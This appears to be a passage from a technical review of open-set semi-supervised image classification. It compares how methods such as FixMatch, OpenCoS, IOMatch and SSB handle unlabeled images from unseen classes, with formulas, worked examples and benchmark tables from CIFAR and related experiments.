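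Two other results give more direct evidence about the outliers. Huang and colleagues' method did better as they raised the number of scene photographs in the pool from 0 to 40,000. They also replaced photographs with random noise, which has no visual content to learn. With 250 labels, accuracy was 91.5% with TinyImageNet, 91.1% with scenes, and 90.8% and 90.0% with two kinds of noise. With 1,000 labels, TinyImageNet gave the lowest accuracy of the four. Real photographs may therefore raise accuracy about a percentage point more than noise does when labels are scarce, but the advantage doesn't hold with more labels.

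Park, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *OpenCoS*, begin with contrastive learning. The program makes two altered copies of each image, and the network learns to give them similar representations and to keep them apart from the copies of other images. For a copy $x$ with partner $x^+$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(h(x, x^+)/T\big)}{\sum_{i} \exp\big(h(x, x_i)/T\big)}$$

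where $h$ is the cosine similarity of two representations, the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including the partner, and $T$ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose a copy of a cat has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner, 0.2 to a dog and 0.1 to a truck. With $T = 0.5$, the loss is 0.44. The truck adds to the sum just as the dog does, so it gives the network one more thing to tell cats apart from.

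Huang and colleagues tried contrastive losses and found them much worse than rotation. They attribute this to contrastive losses pushing apart images of the same class. Park and colleagues run contrastive learning before the classifier starts training, which may keep the two objectives from conflicting.

They also ran the experiment that most ablations leave out. They pretrained one network on the inliers alone and another on inliers and outliers together, then fitted a simple linear classifier to the features with four labels per class:

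| Seen classes | Outliers | Pretrained on inliers | Pretrained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six species | Vehicles | 64.3% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 25.2% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 25.2% | 27.9% |

In the last four rows, outliers outnumbered inliers four to one, so a gain of two or three points is small for 40,000 extra images. The varied photographs of TinyImageNet helped both times, while house numbers helped once and hurt once. The gains in the first two rows are smaller than the usual difference between runs.

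Contrastive pretraining also needs a fairly large network. Park and colleagues found that it did not significantly improve the older methods on the smaller network that most semi-supervised research uses.

### Soft labels for outliers

OpenCoS, the method of Park and colleagues, also gives the outliers labels. It averages the representations of each class's labeled images into a prototype and compares every unlabeled image with the prototypes. If the highest similarity is more than two standard deviations below the average for labeled images, the method treats the image as an outlier. Such an image gets a soft label, a probability for each seen class:

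$$q_c(u) = \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}_c(u)/0.1\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\text{sim}_j(u)/0.1\big)}$$

A wolf with a similarity of 0.6 to the dog prototype and 0.3 to each of the other five gets a label of 80% dog and 4% for each other species. A truck with a similarity of 0.1 to all six gets a label of one sixth for each, so training on it trains the classifier to make uncertain predictions. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a gazelle got a label of about 78% deer, while a pizza got about 10% for each of the ten classes.

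The soft labels enter training through a cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.5. OpenCoS also computes separate batch-normalization statistics for the suspected outliers, which keeps trucks from shifting the statistics for cats. Park and colleagues added the parts one at a time to ReMixMatch, a predecessor of FixMatch, on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class and a pool that was 80% house numbers:

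| Method | Seen-class accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReMixMatch after contrastive pretraining | 22.5% |
| Suspected outliers removed | 50.9% |
| Soft labels for them | 55.3% |
| Separate batch normalization | 56.7% |
| Extra pseudo-labels for the most confident inliers | 58.0% |

Removal accounts for 28 of the 35 points. Training on the suspected outliers, with their own batch normalization, adds another six.

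Those six points may not all come from real outliers. On the six-species task with a pool that was half outliers, the cut-off recognised only 72% of the inliers, so the other 28% were treated as suspected outliers and got soft labels too. A good soft label for a cat mistaken for an outlier puts most of its probability on "cat", so training on it recovers some of what removing the image would have lost.

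Park and colleagues also trained a classifier from scratch on only real outliers and their soft labels, with no images of seen classes. It reached 39.8% accuracy on the six species, where guessing gives 17%, and 26.0% and 21.2% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Images of vehicles can evidently carry information about animals, although much of it must have come from the soft labels, since a network trained on animals produced them.

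OpenCoS's lead over other methods depends on when training stops. With four labels per species, OpenCoS reached 81.3% at the end of training, while FixMatch with the same pretraining reached only 34.9%. At their best checkpoints, OpenCoS reached 81.8% and FixMatch 75.8%. FixMatch had learned the six species fairly well and then lost much of that accuracy, which Park and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the outliers. Someone with enough held-out labels to stop at the right time would have avoided most of that loss.

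### A "none of these" class

A soft label over six species can express doubt, but it can't say that an image shows none of them. The method in *IOMatch* adds a seventh class for this purpose. It combines two predictions that OpenMatch also uses, the softmax probability $p_k$ of each class and the probability $o_k$ with which that class's one-vs-all classifier accepts the image:

$$q_k = p_k \, o_k \quad (k \le K), \qquad q_{K+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j (1 - o_j) = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \, o_j$$

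Suppose there are two seen classes, horse and deer. For a photograph of a truck, softmax gives probabilities of 0.98 for horse and 0.02 for deer, and the one-vs-all classifiers give acceptance probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The products are $0.98 \times 0.3 = 0.294$ for horse and $0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$ for deer, which leaves 0.704 for "none of these".

IOMatch uses the three numbers as a soft target for a separate open-set classifier with $K+1$ outputs. This classifier trains on images whose largest number exceeds 0.5, a low threshold that admits most of the pool. The ordinary classifier for the seen classes trains only on images with a softmax confidence above 0.95 and a "none of these" probability below 0.5. The truck therefore still doesn't contribute to the ordinary classifier's loss, and it influences that classifier only through the features the two classifiers share.

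The difference from removal is clearest when the detector makes a mistake. Suppose softmax gives an oddly posed cat a 0.80 probability of being a cat, but the cat classifier gives it only 0.40, and the other species' classifiers each give it 0.10 for their own species. The target is then 0.32 for cat and 0.66 for "none of these", which is wrong, but the image stays in training. If the cat classifier's probability later rises to 0.70, the target becomes 0.56 for cat and 0.42 for "none of these". *IOMatch* argues that this lets the model correct early mistakes.

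The method did far better than OpenMatch with few labels, and better than FixMatch too:

| Seen / unseen classes | Labels per class | FixMatch | OpenMatch | IOMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 4 | 81.6% | 43.6% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 25 | 92.9% | 66.3% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 / 80) | 4 | 46.3% | 37.5% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 / 80) | 25 | 66.5% | 62.7% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (80 / 20) | 4 | 43.1% | 28.5% | 50.8% |
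| CIFAR-100 (80 / 20) | 25 | 64.4% | 61.2% | 64.8% |

The obvious reading is that IOMatch gains by learning from outliers. But *IOMatch* also includes a comparison on pools with and without outliers, using 50 seen classes of CIFAR-100, and it points elsewhere:

| Labels per class | Method | Outliers in the pool | No outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | FixMatch | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| 4 | IOMatch | 56.1% | 55.9% |
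| 25 | FixMatch | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 25 | IOMatch | 69.8% | 73.3% |

With four labels per class, IOMatch leads FixMatch by 12.2 points when the pool contains outliers and by 10.3 points when it doesn't. Most of the lead therefore remains without outliers, and it probably comes from low-confidence inliers, which FixMatch skips and the open-set classifier trains on. Adding outliers raised IOMatch's own score by only 0.2 points, while repeated runs on this task typically differ by about two. With 25 labels per class, outliers lower IOMatch's score by 3.4 points, nearly as much as they lower FixMatch's.

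*IOMatch* found the open-set loss to be the key to the method's success. But switching off that loss can't show whether training on outliers helps, because it also stops the training on uncertain inliers.

The best evidence that a "none of these" option works comes from detecting unseen-class images. With four labels for each seen animal class, IOMatch reached a balanced accuracy of 75.1% on test images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. OpenMatch reached 14.4%, about what a model would get by calling every image an outlier.

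### When the extra class gets an inlier

The weakness of the extra class is that an image from a seen class, such as a cat, can wrongly get the target "none of these". Chen, Shao and colleagues studied such cases by comparing each unlabeled image's gradient with the direction that ideal supervised training would take. Outliers' gradients were mostly at right angles to that direction. Difficult inliers with a wrong target often had gradients that pointed against it, so each could do more damage than an outlier.

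In a network with millions of parameters, unrelated gradients are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the first finding mainly shows that outliers have no consistent effect on learning the seen classes. Outliers are therefore less harmful than supporters of removal suppose, but the finding is little evidence that they help.

The remedy of Chen, Shao and colleagues changes the unlabeled gradient $g_u$ whenever it conflicts with the labeled gradient $g_s$:

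$$\tilde{g}_u = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s \quad \text{if } g_u \cdot g_s < 0$$

Suppose $g_s = (2, 1)$ and a cat image with the wrong target gives $g_u = (-1, -2)$. Their dot product is −4 and the squared length of $g_s$ is 5, so the formula adds $0.8 \times (2, 1)$ to $g_u$ and leaves $(0.6, -1.2)$, whose dot product with $g_s$ is zero. DS3L would have lowered the weight of this image, while this method keeps the part of its gradient that doesn't oppose $g_s$. In practice, this method corrects the combined gradient of a whole batch.

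With five labels per species, applying the correction to only the shared layers raised IOMatch's accuracy from 89.9% to 91.9%. With 25 labels per species, it made no difference. Applying the correction to all the layers with five labels per species gave 89.6%, slightly below plain IOMatch.

Yuan and colleagues replace the extra class with a place in the feature space. They spread the seen classes evenly around a central point, the hub, and draw uncertain images towards it. To measure uncertainty, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class, and the uncertainty is

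$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1)}$$

With six classes and no evidence for any of them, $u$ is 1. With evidence of 54 for dog and none for the rest, it falls to 0.1. Softmax can't make this distinction. Yuan and colleagues report gains of up to 3.25 points over earlier methods on pools with both outliers and unequal class sizes. Their method also gives more weight to rare classes, so this figure doesn't isolate the benefit of the hub.

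### Keeping the wrong labels

The simplest option is to let FixMatch label the truck as a horse, as Fan and colleagues do in their method, SSB. It trains its classifier on every pseudo-label with a confidence of at least 0.95, whether the image is an inlier or an outlier. SSB uses OpenMatch's one-vs-all detector only to identify outliers at test time.

Training the classifier to label certain trucks as horses pulls their shared features towards those of horses, while detection requires the two to be far apart. SSB therefore passes the shared features through two small networks, called projection heads, one for the classifier and one for the detector. Each head has two layers and can emphasise different parts of the features.

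Fan and colleagues tested the heads on the six species with 25 labels each. The AUROC is the average for vehicles, which were in the pool, and for other kinds of outliers, which were not:

| Images that train the classifier | Projection heads | Seen-class accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the detector accepts | None | 78.1% | 89.7% |
| Those the detector accepts | Separate | 78.5% | 90.9% |
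| All with high confidence | None | 90.3% | 63.5% |
| All with high confidence | One shared | 90.9% | 63.9% |
| All with high confidence | Separate | 91.7% | 94.8% |

Training on all confident images raises accuracy by about 12 points, but without separate heads it ruins detection of unseen classes. On vehicles alone, the AUROC fell to 44%, worse than guessing, as expected, since the classifier had learned to call them animals. Separate heads fixed this but a shared head did not, so the improvement came from the separation rather than the additional layers.

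Some interference remained. Training the detector from the beginning gave an accuracy of 90.2% and an AUROC of 87.9%. Starting its training at epoch 475 of 512 raised accuracy to 91.7% and AUROC to 94.8%, and saved 23 hours of computing.

The other new part of SSB is pseudo-negative mining, which trains the detector on statements about what an image is *not*. If the one-vs-all classifier for class $k$ accepts an unlabeled image with a probability below 0.01, the image becomes a negative example for that class. With $N(u)$ the set of such classes, the loss is

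$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}(u) = -\frac{1}{|N(u)|} \sum_{k \in N(u)} \log\big(1 - p^k(\text{in} \mid u)\big)$$

The program uses a lightly altered copy of each image to select the classes and computes the loss on a heavily altered copy. Suppose the light copy of a truck gets 0.30 for horse, 0.02 for deer and less than 0.01 for the other four species. The truck then becomes a negative example for those four. If the heavy copy gets 0.20 for bird, one of the four, the bird term in the loss is 0.22, and training pushes the 0.20 down.

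A truck belongs to none of the six classes, so any of the six labels would be wrong for it, but all six negative statements are right. For a cat, which is in one of the classes, five of the six negative statements are right. Negative statements are therefore much more reliable than ordinary pseudo-labels. Adding them raised the average AUROC from 90.0% to 94.8%, whereas training the detector on ordinary pseudo-labels gave 89.7%.

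Here the ablation does indicate where the gain comes from. Adding the loss raised the AUROC on vehicles from 89.8% to 99.2%, but on kinds of outliers that the pool didn't contain, it rose only from 90.3% to 90.4%. If the loss had made the detector better in general, both should have risen substantially, so the detector must have learned from the vehicles in the pool. It learned little about other outliers, and Fan and colleagues name the gap between familiar and unfamiliar outliers as a limitation of their method.

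### Do wrong labels help the classifier?

To find out whether filtering helps seen-class accuracy, Fan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the images that train the classifier:

| Rule | Inliers that pass | Seen-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with its usual cut-off | 0.5% | 47.2% |
| Detector with a tuned cut-off | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Confidence of at least 0.95 | 92.1% | 91.7% |

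The detector's usual cut-off rejected almost everything, so its poor result is weak evidence about the effect of outliers. The tuned cut-off is a better test. It accepted fewer vehicles and slightly more inliers than the confidence threshold did, but accuracy was five points lower than with the confidence threshold. About 42% of the images that passed the confidence threshold were vehicles, all with the wrong label.

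Fan and colleagues then used the true labels to remove every vehicle from the pseudo-labeled data. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 88.3%. Because nothing else in SSB changed, including the heads and losses, this is the most direct evidence that wrongly labeled outliers can help a classifier.

SSB classifies about as accurately as FixMatch, which also trains on confident outliers. Over three runs, FixMatch had an accuracy of 91.9% and SSB 91.7%. On CIFAR-100, SSB was ahead by less than one point. SSB's heads and negative examples improve outlier detection, but FixMatch already gets any accuracy benefit from training on outliers.

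It is less clear why a truck labeled "horse" should help a network recognize horses. Fan and colleagues regard such outliers as natural variations of the seen classes. On CIFAR-100, for example, the outliers most confidently labeled "sea" had the sea in the background. But they removed the outliers in the six-species task, where all the outliers are vehicles, which share little with animals except backgrounds such as sky. The vehicles may have helped in another way, for instance by providing many more images on which to train the network to give the same output for two altered copies of an image.

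The finding also seems to contradict the comparison in *IOMatch*, where removing the outliers from the pool raised FixMatch's accuracy by 3.8 points with 25 labels per class. The tests used different classes, which may fully explain the contradiction, but they also differed in what replaced the outliers. Fan and colleagues' loss averages over the full batch, so removing a vehicle's pseudo-label probably left its place empty. With a clean pool, an inlier takes that place, so each step trains on more inliers. Both results make sense if training on a wrongly labeled outlier is better than training on nothing but worse than training on another inlier. A perfect filter could refill the batch with inliers from the same pool, so Fan and colleagues' result is more an argument against leaving gaps than against filtering.

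Park and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet. They used groups of related classes, such as birds or scenery, as the seen classes and all of ImageNet as the unlabeled pool, so up to 98.9% of the pool was outliers. FixMatch worked better when they kept the suspected outliers in its loss, possibly because removing them left too few images to train on.

A pseudo-label on an outlier can still be correct, however. The category tree of Wallin and colleagues allows a finch from an unseen class to be labeled "bird". Their method did better than self-supervised pretraining followed by training on the labels, which suggests that a network can learn more from a rough but correct label than from a task without labels. It matched a fully supervised model on a collection of plant and animal photographs with 20 labels per class. The method needs a tree with a suitable branch for the outliers.

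### From rejecting unseen classes to grouping them

A single "none of these" class groups unseen classes such as airplanes and trucks together. ORCA, the method Cao, Brbić and Leskovec proposed for open-world semi-supervised learning, gives unseen classes their own outputs and sorts the unlabeled images among them. A person could then name each new group by looking at a few of its images.

Grouping is harder than rejection in that the features have to separate the vehicles from one another as well as from the animals. But it can also be easier because, as Fan and colleagues point out, open-world methods often only have to sort the pool they trained on, whereas an outlier detector should also recognise kinds of outliers that the pool never contained.

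## How much unseen-class inputs lower accuracy

Published estimates of how much outliers lower FixMatch's accuracy range from less than one percentage point to about 25, and Fan and colleagues' classifier got worse when they removed the vehicles from its pseudo-labels. Researchers mostly assume that outliers do substantial damage. The review *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*, for example, warns of "severe performance degradation". The size of the loss matters because removing outliers can also remove useful data. If trucks in the unlabeled data lower a classifier's accuracy by only half a percentage point, a detector that throws out good animal photographs along with the trucks isn't worth using.

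### The six-species test

The evidence that made the problem well known is Oliver and colleagues' six-species test from 2018, with 400 labels per species and a pool of four classes, of which anywhere from none to all four were vehicles. Their study covered these methods:

- The Π-Model runs each unlabeled image through the network twice, with random changes, and penalises any difference between the two outputs.
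- Mean Teacher compares the network's output with that of a second network, whose weights are a running average of the first one's.
- VAT is the method with deliberately chosen distortions described earlier. One version adds entropy minimisation.
- Pseudo-Label is the 2013 method by Lee, with a threshold of 0.95.

Only Pseudo-Label had a confidence threshold, and FixMatch did not exist yet. The other methods trained on every image in the pool, however unsure the network was, so the result is mostly evidence about methods without a threshold.

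Oliver and colleagues found that the mismatch hurt all the methods, and that unlabeled data from the wrong classes could make a model worse than the labeled-only baseline. They plotted the errors without tabulating them, but later tests, described above, suggest how large a share of unseen-class inputs it takes for a method to fall below its baseline. VAT and Chen, Zhu and colleagues' method without its filter and soft targets both did slightly better than their baselines at the lowest reported share of unseen-class inputs, and worse once these inputs made up half of the pool.

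Two details of the test make it hard to tell how much the unseen classes lowered accuracy. Oliver and colleagues tuned every method on the ordinary ten-class task and reused those settings, and they acknowledge that retuning might have narrowed the gap. Also, even when the unlabeled data contained no vehicles, it didn't match the labeled classes, because it had no birds or cats.

### The 2024 benchmark and its robustness measures

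Jia, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments*, repeated the exercise with newer methods, including FixMatch. They labeled 20 images in each of five CIFAR-10 classes. They then raised $t$, the share of unlabeled images belonging to the other five classes, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, keeping the size of the unlabeled pool fixed and doing three runs at each step.

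This gives a curve, $\text{Acc}(t)$, of seen-class accuracy against the share of outliers. Jia and colleagues compute its average height (which they call AUC, though it has nothing to do with AUROC), its lowest point, the average change between neighbouring levels, how much the slope varies, and the correlation between accuracy and $t$. Their two overall measures of robustness compare the curve with its starting point:

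$$\sigma_E = \left| \text{Acc}(0) - \int_0^1 \text{Acc}(t)\, dt \right| \qquad \sigma_W = \left| \text{Acc}(0) - \min_t \text{Acc}(t) \right|$$

Lower values count as more robust. These are some of the accuracies behind them, for unseen classes on CIFAR-10:

| Method | No outliers | Average over all shares | Worst share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled only | 64.3% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| UASD | 64.1% | 64.4% | 64.1% |
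| Pseudo-Label | 70.8% | 69.2% | 67.6% |
| VAT | 73.4% | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | 79.8% | 74.7% | 68.1% |
| FixMatch | 70.5% | 60.8% | 47.9% |
| FlexMatch | 80.6% | 73.1% | 61.4% |
| FreeMatch | 81.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% |
| Fix-A-Step | 75.7% | 68.1% | 51.7% |

In the benchmark's overall ranking of neural-network methods by $\sigma_E$, UASD comes first (0.003) and Pseudo-Label second (0.008). FixMatch (0.065) and FreeMatch (0.066) are near the bottom, and Yu and colleagues' filter is last (0.077).

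That ranking is a poor guide to which method to use. UASD is steady because it gained nothing from the pool, and a model that ignored unlabeled data would get a perfect score. The filter of Yu and colleagues has the highest average in the table and stays above the baseline throughout. The ranking also reflects more than the effect of unseen classes. Its figures match the average of four CIFAR tests, two of which used unlabeled images with the colour removed. In one of those two, the accuracy of Yu and colleagues' filter rose from 17.0% to an average of 27.3%, but the formula penalized the rise because it ignores the sign of the difference.

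The average and worst-case accuracies are more useful. By those measures, Pseudo-Label and VAT still beat the baseline when all the unlabeled data came from unseen classes, while FixMatch fell 16 points below it. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch dropped from 49.6% to 25.0%, against a baseline of 44.4%. Yu and colleagues' filter reached only 28.0% there even without outliers. On news articles the range was much narrower, and FixMatch dropped from 97.4% to 92.7%, against a baseline of 96.1%.

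The heavily altered copy of each image that FixMatch trains on is a likelier cause of its unsteady accuracy than the confidence threshold. Jia and colleagues suspect the threshold because it might concentrate training on too narrow a part of the pool, but their version of Pseudo-Label used the same threshold of 0.95 and was among the steadiest methods. Pseudo-Label trains on the prediction that produced the label, so an accepted image has a loss of at most $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05, and a truck labeled "horse" hardly changes the network. FixMatch computes the loss on the heavily altered copy, where it can be many times larger. The larger loss also lets FixMatch-style methods learn more from inliers, which would explain why FlexMatch starts ten points higher than Pseudo-Label.

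Fix-A-Step is designed to prevent this loss of accuracy. It discards the gradient from a batch of unlabeled images whenever that gradient conflicts with the labeled loss. In *Fix-A-Step*'s own experiments, this let Pseudo-Label beat MixMatch at every level of mismatch. But in the benchmark, where it was combined with FixMatch, its lowest accuracy was 51.7%.

### Adding outliers is different from replacing inliers

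In both tests the pool keeps its size, so every outlier takes the place of an inlier. The alternative is to leave the inliers alone and add outliers to them. Starting from 20,000 inliers, the two designs give these pools:

| Outliers | Inliers when outliers are added | Inliers when outliers replace them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
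| 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

A method that ignored outliers perfectly would keep the same accuracy throughout the middle column. In the right-hand column, its accuracy would still decline, reaching the labeled-only baseline in the last row, because it would have fewer and fewer animals to learn from. A decline toward the baseline is therefore not evidence that outliers do harm, but a drop well below it is, since a lack of inliers alone should not push accuracy that low. FixMatch's 47.9% is low enough to be evidence of harm, whereas a lack of inliers could explain most of FlexMatch's fall from 80.6% to 61.4%.

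He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, built their benchmark around this objection. They took the first five CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) as seen, with 100 labels in all, and the other five as unseen. In one series they fixed the inliers and added up to 25,000 outliers. In another they fixed the outliers and varied the inliers. They don't state the sizes of the fixed groups, but the two series have almost identical results at one point, which suggests that each group had 5,000 images. If so, their figures show what happens to a pool of 5,000 inliers when 5,000 outliers join it, and then when the inliers leave:

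| Method | Inliers only | Inliers and outliers | Outliers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7% | 66.8% | 65.3% |
| VAT | 71.0% | 67.7% | 64.0% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 54.7% | 41.9% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 71.7% | 62.6% |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 72.3% | 48.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | 77.2% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 60.6% | 55.5% |

Replacing the whole pool lowers FlexMatch's accuracy by 14.4 points. Adding the outliers accounts for 5.3 of those points, and losing the inliers accounts for the other 9.1. Losing the inliers accounts for more of the drop in every row except OpenMatch's, so the older design exaggerates the harm from outliers.

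However, the split depends on the order. The labeled-only baseline reached 61.7% accuracy. Relative to this baseline, adding a pool of pure outliers raised FlexMatch's accuracy by about one point and Pseudo-Label's by more than three, but lowered FixMatch's by 20 points. The gains may come from other parts of the methods, such as how they alter the labeled images, rather than from the outliers.

Unseen-class inputs greatly lower the accuracy of some methods but barely affect others. In experiments by He et al., with 25,000 outliers and the inliers unchanged, FreeMatch's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 44.0%, FixMatch's from 61.2% to 36.5%, and that of OpenMatch, which has an outlier detector, from 71.3% to 47.3%. Pseudo-Label lost about two percentage points and UASD lost none. He et al. conclude that unseen classes do not necessarily impair a model, but their results support this only for some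 methods. Yu et al. had used a similar design in 2020, adding scene photographs to a fixed set of inliers, and MixMatch's error more than doubled.

Even this design does not fully isolate the effect of the outliers, because training draws a fixed number of unlabeled images per step. With 5,000 inliers and 25,000 outliers, a batch of 448 contains about 75 inliers on average, instead of the 448 it would contain without outliers, so training uses each inlier a sixth as often. A stricter test would keep the number of inliers per batch constant and enlarge the batch to fit the outliers.

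### Labels, similarity and the share of outliers

In *IOMatch*'s comparison, outliers lowered FixMatch's accuracy by 1.7 points with four labels per class and by 3.8 points with 25. The risk of doing worse than the labeled-only baseline is also greatest when labels are plentiful. In the rerun described earlier, the baseline's error was 73% with five labels per species, so FixMatch could train on thousands of mislabeled vehicles and still have a much lower error. With 400 labels per species, the baseline's error was between 20% and 24%, and a much smaller disturbance was enough to make FixMatch worse than the baseline.

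Outliers that resemble the seen classes tend to lower accuracy less than dissimilar ones. He and colleagues added 5,000 outliers from a single class, either an unseen CIFAR-10 class or a handwritten digit, and the digits lowered accuracy more for most methods. FlexMatch scored between 64.0% and 68.2% with the CIFAR-10 classes and between 58.6% and 61.9% with the digits, and VAT showed a similar gap. Similar outliers are harder to detect, but they seem to be less harmful to a classifier that trains on them, which fits Fan and colleagues' view of them as variations on the seen classes.

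Digits are an extreme case, however, because they differ from photographs in colour, texture and layout. They could lower accuracy through their effect on the batch-normalization statistics, as the pictures of clothing did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The result doesn't show how trucks and wolves compare in their effect on accuracy.

FixMatch doesn't follow the pattern. Digits and trucks each raised its accuracy from 61.2% to around 70%, while frogs lowered it to 50.4%. It is hard to see why frogs should be so much worse than handwritten digits for a classifier of airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. Some of the difference may be chance, since He et al. list standard deviations for most methods but not for FixMatch.

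FlexMatch and VAT, but again not FixMatch, were also more accurate when the outliers came from several unseen classes rather than one. With 5,000 outliers in both cases, FlexMatch scored 65.8% when all were trucks and 71.5% when they came from all five unseen classes. VAT scored 60.6% and 67.7%. This is possibly because a single unseen class tends to get a single wrong label, which distorts what the model learns about that one seen class.

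Adding more outliers usually lowered accuracy further, but not in proportion to their number. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 labels, the first 10,000 outliers cut FixMatch's accuracy from 44.1% to 22.3%, and the next 15,000 lowered it by less than five points more. On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch's accuracy fell five points with the first 5,000 outliers, three with the next 15,000, and nearly five with the last 5,000.

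Seen-class accuracy rose with more outliers for methods that sort unseen classes into separate groups. As the number of outliers increased from 5,000 to 25,000, the seen-class accuracy of ORCA rose from 51.2% to 68.2%, and that of SORL, a later method of the same type, rose from 50.2% to 72.9%. These methods choose among seen and unseen classes together, so their figures are not comparable with the 61.7% baseline. But the increases support the idea that much of the harm comes from forcing outliers into seen classes.

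Unseen-class inputs generally lowered accuracy less on datasets other than CIFAR. On 100 ImageNet classes with 5,000 labels, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 28.2% to 25.4%, and on tabular forest measurements it rose by about one percentage point. On bird photographs, FixMatch stayed near 50%, while FlexMatch fell from 52.9% to 41.3%.

### Well-tuned and badly tuned comparisons

How well researchers train the models can matter as much as the outliers. An earlier paper had reported that the Π-Model cut the baseline's error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.9% to 12.4%. When Oliver and colleagues spent 1,000 tuning trials on each method, including the baseline, the error fell only from 20.3% to 16.4%. A larger network with strong regularization reached 13.4% using only the labeled data. Published baseline errors for the six-species task differ by almost four points, so whether a method with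 22% error appears to help or hurt depends on which baseline it is compared with.

The semi-supervised methods need the same care, and the two recent benchmarks look weak here. Jia and colleagues' FixMatch reached only 70.5% on five classes with 20 labels each, even though the pool had no outliers. In *IOMatch*, FixMatch reached 92.9% on six animal classes with 25 labels each and all the vehicles in the pool as outliers. A classifier that gets about three in ten seen-class images wrong probably also mislabels more outliers, and it has fewer correct pseudo-labels to offset them. In Chen, Fu and colleagues' test, house numbers made up half of the pool but lowered FixMatch's accuracy by less than a point. The drops of 20 points or more therefore seem to reflect a poorly trained FixMatch, and one to four points seems a better estimate for a well-trained one. That estimate is based on only a few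 tests, none of which had a pool with 82% outliers like the bird pool.

Somebody with few labels could not easily measure a loss of that size. Oliver and colleagues worked out how many held-out labels it takes to be 95% confident that a measured error is within one point of the true one. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400$$

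which is several times the number of labels in any of their training sets.

### Pretrained models

Most practitioners now start from a network already trained on a large collection of other images, which raises the labeled-only accuracy that training with unlabeled data has to beat. Oliver and colleagues found this effect in 2018, in a test where the unlabeled data contained no unseen classes. A network trained on ImageNet and then on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels had an error of 12.1%, compared with 13.1% for their best semi-supervised method. When they removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10's, the error was 12.9%.

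Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, did the same for two much stronger models, CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They chose six tasks on which these models do poorly without further training, such as grading medical scans of the retina and estimating distances from a car. They gave each task two different numbers of labels. Their experiments had no unseen classes either. The table gives average accuracies with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network frozen:

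| Training | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| FlexMatch | 56.2% | 48.6% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 50.2% |

SoftMatch, which weights unlabeled images by confidence instead of discarding those below a threshold as FixMatch does, helped CLIP. With DINOv2, all three methods did worse than training on the labels alone. The worst case was the distance task with five labels per class, where FixMatch scored 14.8% against a labeled-only baseline of 46.7%. Starting SoftMatch from the trained labeled-only model didn't solve the problem in the three tasks that Zhang and colleagues tried. Every unlabeled image belonged to a seen class, so a method can fall far below the baseline without outliers. Such a fall is therefore weaker evidence that outliers cause the harm than it appeared to be in the 2018 test.

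Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisy pseudo-labels erode what the network learned in pretraining. To address this, they average the labels that several fine-tuned models assign, without using a confidence threshold. This raised the average accuracies to between 60% and 62%. If the pool contained trucks, the method would give every truck an animal label, but they did not test this case.

*Unlabeled Data vs. Pre-trained Knowledge* (2025) includes a test with outliers, which uses 100 labels for each CIFAR-10 class and all of CIFAR-100 as the unlabeled pool. The paper concludes that fine-tuning a pretrained vision-language model on the labels alone is better when the pool contains unseen classes. This is reasonable practical advice, but the paper compares using a pretrained model with using the pool, so it doesn't measure how outliers affect a pretrained model that trains on them.

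*A Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Classification* comes closest to such a measurement. It used the bird and fungus collections, in which a large majority of species are unseen. Semi-supervised methods could use the unseen species to improve accuracy in networks trained from scratch. The same methods also helped pretrained networks, but there the unseen species often lowered accuracy. The most robust method was to fine-tune on the labeled data first and then train on the resulting model's predictions for the unlabeled pool. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, FixMatch lost more than 20 points even though the image network had also been trained on ImageNet.

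A plausible reason for the reversal is that images of unseen species help a network learn general visual features, such as feathers and beaks, but also train it on wrong labels. A network trained from scratch benefits from learning those features. A pretrained network already has most of them, so the main effect is the harm from the wrong labels.

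## Whether unseen-class inputs can be recognised without labeled examples of them

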